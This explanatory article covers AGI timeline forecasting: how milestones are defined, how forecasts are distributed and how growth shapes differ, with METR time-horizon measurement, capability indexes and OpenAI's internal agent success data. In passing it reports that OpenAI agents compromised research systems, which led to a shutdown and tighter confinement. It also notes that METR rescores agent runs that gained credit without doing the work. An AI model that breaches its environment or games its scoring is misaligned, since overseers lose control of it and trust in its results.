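# Forecasting when AGI will arrive: whether AI progress is linear, and how to plan a life around an uncertain date

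## What an AGI timeline forecast claims

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, such as writing software, preparing a legal case, designing an experiment or managing a budget. Company heads, researchers and professional forecasters publish timelines, and their dates range from 2027 to mid-century and beyond.

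A complete timeline forecast gives a probability distribution over possible dates, usually with some probability left for "never". It also needs a milestone, precise enough that people could later agree whether it had happened, and a condition, most often that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Public statements tend to lack at least one of these. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, collects several. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in June 2026 that AGI was only a few years out, but gave no probability or condition. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2026 that if the exponential trend continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI beats humans at essentially everything. He gave a condition, but nearly all the uncertainty is about whether that condition will hold.

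A forecast can't be scored unless it states a probability. Anthropic predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises the question of how likely the company thought this was, since some of its wording ("we expect") implies a chance above 50% and other wording does not. If the date passes without AGI, that would count heavily against a forecast of 90% but only slightly against one of 20%.

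### Which milestone

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, divides progress toward and beyond AGI into named stages. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the first stage, the Automated Coder, begins when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An Automated Coder might still need people to decide which experiments are worth running.

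The Superhuman AI Researcher removes that dependence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the stage at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. A later stage, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is much stricter than "most cognitive work", but it is what the group's members mean by AGI when they give a date for it. They place superintelligence, meaning vastly superhuman AI, after that stage. The first two definitions rest on a choice that no company will ever face so starkly, so outsiders will have to infer what a company would choose, and they will probably disagree.

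Much apparent disagreement about AGI timelines comes from people forecasting different stages of AI development. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, but gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. A newspaper could truthfully report either prediction as the group's forecast for "AGI".

Small changes in wording can distort a forecast far more than that. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. AI Impacts also asked when people could build machines to carry out any *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the combined date was more than 60 years later. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could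 presumably do every job, and it is hard to see what fact about AI could explain the gap.

Some milestones lie outside the laboratory. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists several that people conflate when they talk about "timelines": a system with some capability, an effect in the physical world, the end of meaningful human involvement in AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events. A worker wondering about a particular job needs another date, when employers in that trade adopt the technology. This could come years after a system can do the work, or somewhat before any system deserves to be called AGI.

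Two people can agree on the milestone and share a view of the technology, yet still differ by years. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI's review of a forecasting survey, explains that one forecaster may expect late AGI because scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, will rise slowly, while another may expect the scores to rise quickly but think they reveal little about the ability to do real jobs. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and the start-up Mechanize. New benchmark results will not settle such a dispute, because both sides predicted them.

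### The most likely year, the median and the tail

In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 9% in 2030, and smaller chances in each later year, with 10% left for "never". The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. But the chances for 2027 to 2029 add up to only 45%, so the median, the date by which the total reaches 50%, falls in 2030. The remaining 46%, including the 10% for "never", is the tail. The forecast has no average date because "never" has no numerical value.

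Most AGI forecasts are skewed in this way. AGI cannot arrive earlier than today, but there is no limit on how late it could arrive, so the distribution has a long right tail. The tail makes the median later but doesn't move the mode. In the example, the mode has an 82% chance of being the wrong year, but it is still the best single guess.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known timeline of recent years, tells a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Many readers took the title as the date by which its authors expected AGI. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, reports that between April 2025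 and January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

The press reported this as a retreat from 2027. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, for instance, described a delay of about three years, with autonomous coding now due in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project objected that such articles compared the mode of the old forecast with a different kind of figure. The new figure came from running the group's model once with every input at its median value. The result of such a run can differ noticeably from the median of many runs with varied inputs. The articles also presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, although the inputs shown were Lifland's.

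The objection is correct, but the headlines were closer to the truth than it suggests. The newspapers got both the original and revised dates wrong, but the gap between them was roughly right. Kokotajlo's median date moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

A scenario must include details that no forecaster could expect to get right. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said he and his co-authors had tried to depict what they thought most likely on the large questions, and then had to commit to specifics. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story's AIs develop. The whole story is less likely than any one of its parts, so the distribution published alongside it is a better source for probabilities.

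The tail of a forecast matters most to anyone making plans. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%, which still allows for a large chance that it will not have arrived by then. Its guide also gives a reason to expect an uneven distribution, which a median alone would not show. Spending on computing power and the number of researchers cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030, so either AI can sustain its own progress by about then, or progress slows. On that view, a good share of the probability falls in the next few years, and the rest is spread thinly over a long period afterwards.

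### What the forecast assumes people will do

Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their 2027 forecast. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, likewise notes that the dates move later if companies or governments agree to limit the pace. A forecast of this kind describes what the technology allows. If governments halted large training runs next spring, a later arrival would not refute the forecast, because its assumption would not have held.

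Someone deciding whether to start a six-year degree needs the unconditional probability, which also requires an estimate of how likely a slowdown is. If the chance of AGI by some date is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%, then the overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Two forecasters with identical views of the technology could get 58% and 40% because they disagree about politics, with one putting the chance of a slowdown at 5% and the other at 50%.

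### Shapes of growth, and what "linear" means

Most timelines extend some measured trend into the future, and the answer depends heavily on the shape of the extension.

- Linear growth adds the same amount in each period: 1, 2, 3, 4.
- Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor: 1, 2, 4, 8. Its doubling time is constant. In symbols, a quantity that starts at h and doubles every d months reaches h × 2^(t/d) after t months.
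- Superexponential growth has a doubling time that itself shrinks, so each doubling comes sooner than the last.
- An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows as it nears a ceiling.
- A step, or jump, is a sudden gain far above what the earlier trend predicted. Forecasters measure it in years of earlier progress gained at once.

Charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the gap between 1 and 10 is the same height as the gap between 10 and 100. Exponential growth appears there as a straight line. Superexponential growth bends upward, an S-curve starts straight and then flattens, and truly linear growth flattens steadily from the start.

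"AI progress is linear" can therefore mean two opposite things. It can mean that AI gains a fixed amount of ability each year, which is a shrinking gain relative to what it can already do. It can also mean that progress is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so AI's abilities multiply at regular intervals. People who expect AGI very soon often use the second meaning. One method Lifland and colleagues use is a "linear extrapolation" of the recent rate of progress, which assumes that automation doesn't speed up progress any further. This method forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027.

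The word "linear" also has no settled meaning until someone says what is on the vertical axis. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, where every degree is the same size. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing by how much. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that going from tasks that take a person 3 minutes to tasks that take 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on a logarithmic chart.

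A forecaster who extends a straight line through past data gets different dates on different axis scales, so choosing a scale is already a prediction about what will stay constant. Once a curve has been chosen, rescaling the axis does not change when it crosses a given threshold.

### A worked example: from one hour to one year

The shapes are easiest to compare using real numbers. The evaluation group METR measures AI systems by their time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system can complete at a given success rate, here 50%. The tasks are mostly software work. In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about 1 hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of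 about 3.6 months. The later figure comes from newer and harder tasks, so the two measurements are not directly comparable, and the calculations below are illustrations.

Take as the target a work-year of 2,000 hours. That is 74 times the November 2026 figure, or 6.2 doublings.

If progress is linear, a gain of 26 hours in 20 months is 1.3 hours a month, and the remaining 1,973 hours would take about 126 years. If progress is exponential, 6.2 doublings remain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of around 7 months for 2019 to 2025, and at that rate they would take about 43 months. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would take about 22 months. If progress is superexponential, with the first doubling taking 3.6 months and each later one taking 10% less time than the one before, the target is about 17 months away.

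| Shape | Rule from November 2026 | Time to 2,000 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Add 1.3 hours a month | 126 years | 2153 |
| Exponential, older rate | Double every 7 months | 43 months | mid-2030 |
| Exponential, recent rate | Double every 3.6 months | 22 months | autumn 2028 |
| Superexponential | First doubling 3.6 months, each next one 10% shorter | 17 months | spring 2028 |
| S-curve, ceiling of 4,000 hours | Start near the recent rate, then slow | 26 months | early 2029 |
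| S-curve, ceiling of 1,000 hours | Start near the recent rate, then slow | never | – |
| Step | Gain one year of progress at once, then the recent rate | 10 months | autumn 2027 |

The linear row gives a date more than a century later than any other row, and it already fits the data poorly. At a steady 1.3 hours a month, the horizon would have been well below zero at the start of 2025. A more serious problem is that the two S-curves have almost the same slope today, so they would be hard to distinguish using present measurements, yet one reaches the target within about two years and the other never does. The timing of a slowdown has also been hard to forecast. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and expected it to ease in 2026 or 2027, once companies had used up the quick gains from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Growth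 had not eased by November 2026, when the doubling time of 3.6 months still amounted to tenfold a year.

In the superexponential row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the doubling times add up to a finite total, here 36 months, and the formula gives an infinite horizon in November 2029. This is less absurd than it sounds, because a system that could finish any project a person could, however long, would have no upper limit on this measure. Forecasters disagree strongly about how much doubling times will shrink, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) names that dispute as one of two major weaknesses of forecasting from time horizons.

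Errors in the starting figure change the forecast date less than the choice of target does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent growth rate. By contrast, two forecasters who agree on every measurement and on the growth rate will differ by 25 months if one thinks a horizon of one work-month (167 hours) is enough for some milestone and the other requires ten work-years.

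The other weakness that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead name is that it is unclear what horizon would correspond even to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would.

A system with a 2,000-hour horizon would succeed half the time at year-long tasks of the kind METR sets, which are largely software problems with answers that a program can check. That would not by itself be AGI, because most cognitive work is messier and few employers would accept a 50% failure rate on a year's work. Agents already do worse on real work than on the tests at much shorter lengths. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, when the test horizon was approaching 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that the famous charts mislead about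 both the level of AI ability and its growth. If the horizon on real work is about 3 hours, a work-year is 3.2 doublings further away than it is on the tests. That adds 11 months at the recent rate and 22 at the older one, and more if progress on real work is also slower.

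## Choosing a measure of progress and checking it against real work

Most recent timelines extrapolate from either METR's time horizon or an index that combines many benchmarks. Both are based on tests, so a forecaster who relies on one needs to know how its makers turn test results into a number and how well that number matches what AI agents achieve in ordinary use.

### How METR measures a time horizon

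METR's method starts with a set of tasks, 170 of them in the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Sixty-six are single decisions that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that take from one minute to about 30 hours. The other seven are research engineering problems that take about eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples.

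Next, METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half, so a very slow attempt counts for less. The testers generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The original study used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

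METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how AI agents then attempt the tasks. Staff connect each model to software that lets it use tools. They adjust this set-up on a small separate group of tasks, then run the agent six times on every task in the main set. A program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got the score without doing the work, and rescore them.

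Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, whatever the value of k.

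Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which makes k about 0.86. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would then have these chances:

| Task length for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

The curve averages over tasks that differ a great deal, so a model with a two-hour 50% horizon does not have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

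Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon does not measure how long an agent works. Combining small tasks does not make a longer one either. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up.

### One scale for models that took different tests

Measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks that humans have been timed on, and METR has not measured every model. A capability index combines results from the many other benchmarks, even when no two models were tested on the same set. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI.

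The idea comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who took different exams. Each model has an unknown ability, C, and each test has an unknown difficulty, D. In the simplest version, the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(D − C)), so a model is expected to score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once. Fuller versions also account for how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones.

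Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one, while model B scores 73% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one. Both models took the medium test, so the formula can compare them. It puts B one unit above A, and the hard test two units above the easy one. It also predicts scores on the tests each model hasn't taken. A should score about 27% on the hard test, and B about 88% on the easy one. If the models had no test in common, and no third model connected them, the index could not compare them.

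Kwa and colleagues point out that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to do it, whereas an index infers a test's difficulty from the models' scores. This is why METR's results are in hours and an index's units have no everyday meaning.

The two scales can still be compared. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses a rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Ten points then correspond to a fourfold increase in task length, and fifteen to an eightfold increase. A straight line on an ECI chart therefore means the time horizon is growing exponentially. If the horizon instead grew linearly, from one hour to two, three and four, the index would gain 5 points, then 2.9, then 2.1, and its chart would flatten.

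A modest-looking rise in the index therefore means a large increase in the horizon. OpenAI tracks its models on its own version of Epoch's index. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts the rise at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024. At five points per doubling, the horizon grows 7-fold in a year with a 14-point rise and nearly 10-fold with 16.4.

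The conversion is weakest for the newest models, which forecasters most want to assess. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate extends a relationship found among earlier models to a range where METR had few tasks, and it relies on one company's internal index. Averaging benchmarks into an index also doesn't remove the faults they share. An average of forty benchmarks cancels some of their quirks, but if all forty consist of tidy problems with known answers, it only measures performance on that kind of problem.

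### Objections to METR's chart

METR's tasks are tidier than real work by design. A program has to score them, so they leave little room for judgement about what counts as a good result. The agent doesn't compete or cooperate with other agents, one mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. METR's researchers listed these differences and rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result.

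METR accepts that agents do worse on messy tasks, but it found that success rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of its tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is a good answer for forecasting, because a lower starting point matters much less than slower progress, but it is limited because even the messier tasks had to be automatically scorable. In later work, METR found that performance falls substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running a scoring program. Kwa and colleagues say their experiments cannot rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work that would automate a software engineer's job.

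Witkin considers the human timings a more serious weakness. The HCAST team recruited 140 people, mainly through METR staff's professional networks. The time horizon study used 286 of their successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task. METR also paid the participants $50–100 an hour, so slower workers earned more. If they took longer than they needed, the recorded times are too long and the AI horizons are inflated.

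Witkin also describes a bonus that countered the incentive to take longer for more hourly pay. The fastest person to complete a task received their full hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent on it. On a task averaging four hours, someone on $100 an hour could gain $100 by taking an extra hour, but would risk losing a $400 bonus. Only a few people did each task, so the chance of winning the bonus was considerable. Still, the sample is small and unrepresentative, and three timings are too few to show how much skilled people's times vary.

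METR itself thinks its times are longer than an expert would need in ordinary work, for a different reason. Its testers start each task with little context, as a new employee or a freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few of METR's own software problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If either error affected short and long tasks equally, it would shift every horizon by a similar factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. But if it inflated the times for long tasks more than for short ones, the chart would show faster growth than occurred. Familiarity with a project probably does help more on a ten-hour problem than on a ten-second one, so this possibility deserves more attention than the average size of the error.

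About 34% of all HCAST tasks also have published solutions, so a model may succeed by recalling a solution from its training data. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 task families in METR's study. Of these, 11 consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another 10 consisted of tasks that were public without solutions.

In May 2026 the leading model on METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of about 16 hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that this does not show whether the model can do most of what a person can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new two-hour film and discussing the plot sensibly. Task length is a poor measure of difficulty across different kinds of work, as METR's own results show. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range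 over several orders of magnitude. It estimated only 0.6 doublings a year for Tesla's self-driving system, although growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any field it examined. Even within software, GPT-5 consistently succeeds at some tasks and consistently fails at others of similar length, so something besides length determines which ones it can do.

Marcus also calls 50% success a low bar and wants figures for 95% or 99%. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks would distort the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. The formula above, with k at 0.86, makes the 99% horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of only about 8 minutes. That is an extrapolation, since nobody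 has measured the curve at 99%, but a forecaster who needs a dependable AI can expect to wait years longer than one who can check its work and discard the failures.

The shortage of long tasks has caused the most visible trouble. To place the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and by early 2026 the best models were completing some of the hardest ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at the recent rate, so the estimate could not show whether the model had jumped ahead of the trend. Some shorter tasks are scarce too. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the stretch of the chart between roughly 1.5 and 3.5 hours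 rests on just 14 tasks, mostly security puzzles and machine learning exercises of a kind that companies could train for directly.

METR warned users in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable, and by November it had added harder tasks. These help measure performance near the old ceiling, but they make earlier and later figures not directly comparable. None of the new tasks comes from anyone's ordinary work, so adding them doesn't address the complaint about realism.

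### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

The best available evidence on that complaint is a September 2026 post by OpenAI. OpenAI used an AI agent to review the tasks researchers had given its coding agents, estimate how long each would have taken a person, and judge whether the coding agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

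According to the November update, agents working on their own completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, double the 23% of March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models, according to OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports rates of 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure.

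Google has released less. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes the model's 217-page safety report, which includes an assessment of how far AI has automated machine learning research at Google DeepMind. The release included a chart of success by task length like OpenAI's, but it covers only one period, so it can show the model's level of success but not how fast success rates are growing.

Naam uses these sources to calculate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for researchers who gave agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Converting ECI scores into time horizons gives much longer estimates: about 6 hours for Google (41 times as long) and 9 hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

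OpenAI's two November percentages allow a rough check. A 46% success rate means odds of 0.85 to 1, and 35% means odds of 0.54 to 1, so doubling the task length divided the odds by about 1.6. The middle of the shorter band is about 2 hours 50 minutes. If the same ratio holds for shorter tasks, halving that length 3.4 times raises the odds to 4 to 1, so the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes.

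The match with Naam's figure is partly luck. His calculation allows for unsolvable tasks and this one doesn't, so the raw success rate on short tasks is probably lower than the two longer bands would predict. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because it extends a line through two points to tasks a tenth as long. Changing the 35% to 33% would give an answer of 24 minutes, and changing it to 37% would give a little under 10. Still, all of these answers are far below nine hours, and no reasonable reading of OpenAI's data closes the gap.

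Much of the gap may arise because METR counts the hours a newcomer would need. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, the 5- to 18-fold difference in speed between contractors and maintainers would account for most of the 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of about 2 to 7 for messiness and everything else. Naam allows for this difference, putting it at up to tenfold. It makes METR's chart less wrong as a measurement, but the problem remains for anyone who uses the chart to forecast when agents will replace experienced staff, since those staff work at the faster speed.

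### A constant gap or slower growth

As Naam acknowledges, exponential growth soon makes up a constant shortfall. The 33-fold gap is almost exactly five doublings, so at 3.6 months each it delays a forecast based on the tests by 18 months. The 41-fold gap at Google delays it by 19 months. Naam says the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates real task lengths more than a hundredfold, but even a hundredfold gap is only about 6.6 doublings, or two years.

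Slower growth causes a much longer delay, because the delay grows with the distance to the target. If the target is a work-month at 80% success, starting from nine hours leaves 4.2 doublings, or 15 months at the recent rate. Starting from 16 minutes leaves 9.3 doublings, or 33 months at the same rate but 65 months if each doubling takes seven months. At that slower rate, every further tenfold increase in task length would take 23 months instead of 12.

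Naam's evidence for slower growth is that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicted. Applying the calculation above to OpenAI's March and October figures at first seems to support him. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, a doubling time of about 19 months. At that pace, the horizon would take more than 14 years to reach a work-month.

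The 50% horizon, by contrast, rises from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time on METR's tests.

One possible reason for the disagreement is the unsolvable tasks that Naam mentions. METR confirmed that people could do every task in its original set, but nobody checks this before asking an agent for help at work. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, no agent could exceed 80% success, and the measured 80% horizon would barely move however much the agents improved. The next table assumes that the same share of requests was impossible in both months and repeats the calculation for the rest.

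| Share of requests impossible | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 1.0 to 3.0 hours | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 1.2 to 4.1 hours | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 minutes | 6 months |

The doubling time at 50% hardly depends on the assumption, while the doubling time at 80% changes threefold. So Naam's choice of 80% is reasonable for judging whether people can rely on agents, but a poor one for measuring growth from workplace records unless someone first establishes how many failures were the agent's fault. He does adjust for impossible tasks, but the size of that adjustment largely determines the growth rate he will find.

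The period he uses also makes the comparison difficult. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research systems. It later confined its Astra model to more secure environments. These restrictions may have changed which agents researchers used and what they asked of them between June and October. OpenAI also revised its method between the two posts.

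This kind of adjustment also can't correct the records for changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, success rises without any improvement in the models. If they respond to better agents by delegating harder tasks of the same length, the records understate progress. OpenAI warned about such changes in its November report, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). METR's fixed tasks avoid this problem, which is a good reason to keep using them to estimate growth rates even though they overstate the level of ability.

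AI's time horizon is much shorter on real work than on the tests, and it is probably growing modestly more slowly. With doubling times of 5.0 months on real work and 3.6 on the tests, the gap would have widened by about half between March and October. Naam is therefore probably right that the gap is growing, but these figures don't establish the near-standstill in real-work progress that would push dates into the 2040s. If the 50% horizon on real work keeps growing at this rate from 2.2 hours, it will reach a work-month about 31 months after October 2026, in spring 2029. On METR's tests, the same target is less than ten months away.

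### From code written to software released

Even a perfect record of completed tasks would not show whether the work produced anything. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at what programmers released and found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

Both results can be true even if the code is sound. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase), while deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval take as long as before. The whole job then takes 77% of its former time, and releases rise by 30%. If coding became instantaneous, they would rise by only 56%. The 36% is inferred from the two headline figures, not measured by the study, and the 180% is the top of its range, so the true share could be quite different. Some of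 the extra code may also have been worth little.

Releases are a bad measure for forecasting what AI systems can do, because they depend on managers, customers and the speed of everyone else's work. For a programmer who wants to know when employers will need fewer programmers, a 30% rise in releases is closer to the evidence needed than time horizons are. But that figure arrives late and reflects the tools people used during the study, not the strongest models available by the time anyone reads it.

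## Fitting the trend and testing whether its slope has changed

Most timelines depend more on how fast AI is improving than on how capable it is now. Forecasters estimate the growth rate by fitting a line to the measured abilities of past models. They also have to judge whether one line is enough, because a rate that doubled last year implies much earlier dates than one that has held since 2019.

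### From a scatter of models to a doubling time

The usual fit includes only frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model when they came out. The forecaster plots the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date, then finds the straight line with the smallest total squared distance from the points:

log₂ h = a + bt

Here h is the horizon, t is the date, and b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 1/b years. Capability indexes are already on a scale of this kind, so they need no logarithm.

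On its revised tasks, METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The time horizon doubled 6.5 times in those 986 days, so a line through these two models alone has a doubling time of 151 days. METR's line fitted to all the frontier models since 2023 has a doubling time of 131 days, because the models in between don't lie on the two-point line.

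METR's headline doubling time was about 7 months in March 2025, 131 days in January 2026 and about 3.6 months in November 2026. These figures cover different periods and use different tasks, so they do not by themselves show that growth has been speeding up all along. METR's January figures make it possible to separate the effect of the period from the effect of the tasks. The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals.

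| Models in the fit | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using old scores for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In each column, only the starting date changes, and the doubling time roughly halves. In each of the lower two rows, the models are mostly the same, and the new tasks shorten the doubling time by about a fifth. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

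The November figure is about 110 days, which is no faster than METR's January data showed for models since 2024. The comparison is rough because the November tasks were new again. METR's series is good evidence that growth has been faster since 2024 than before, but weak evidence that it sped up again during 2026.

METR calculates its intervals by resampling. It repeatedly draws tasks at random from its own set, so that some count more than once and others drop out, and refits the line each time. The interval of 107 to 161 days shows how much the answer might vary if METR had written different tasks of the same kind. It does not account for a different starting year, and the 89-day figure falls outside it. The method also assumes that a straight line is the right shape. Even this partial uncertainty has a large effect over two years, because doubling every 161 days multiplies the horizon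 by 23 and doubling every 107 days multiplies it by 113.

### One slope or two

A line with a break, or hinge, has this form:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)

The slope is b before date T and b + c afterwards. Setting c to zero gives the single line, so the broken line can never fit past data worse than the single line does. A fair comparison must therefore penalize the broken line's extra flexibility.

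One common method, the Bayesian information criterion, adds a penalty for each extra parameter. A break in the trend adds two parameters, its date and the change in slope. METR's January fit used 11 frontier models, so a broken line scores better than a straight one only if it cuts the total squared error by more than 35%.

Another method is to test each curve on data that wasn't used to fit it. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested eight curves this way, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models, scored its predictions for later ones, then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the test. The main score was the prediction error over the following six months. Frequent releases can look like fast progress, so Epoch AI also ran the test on daily values interpolated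 between releases, and the broad conclusions did not change.

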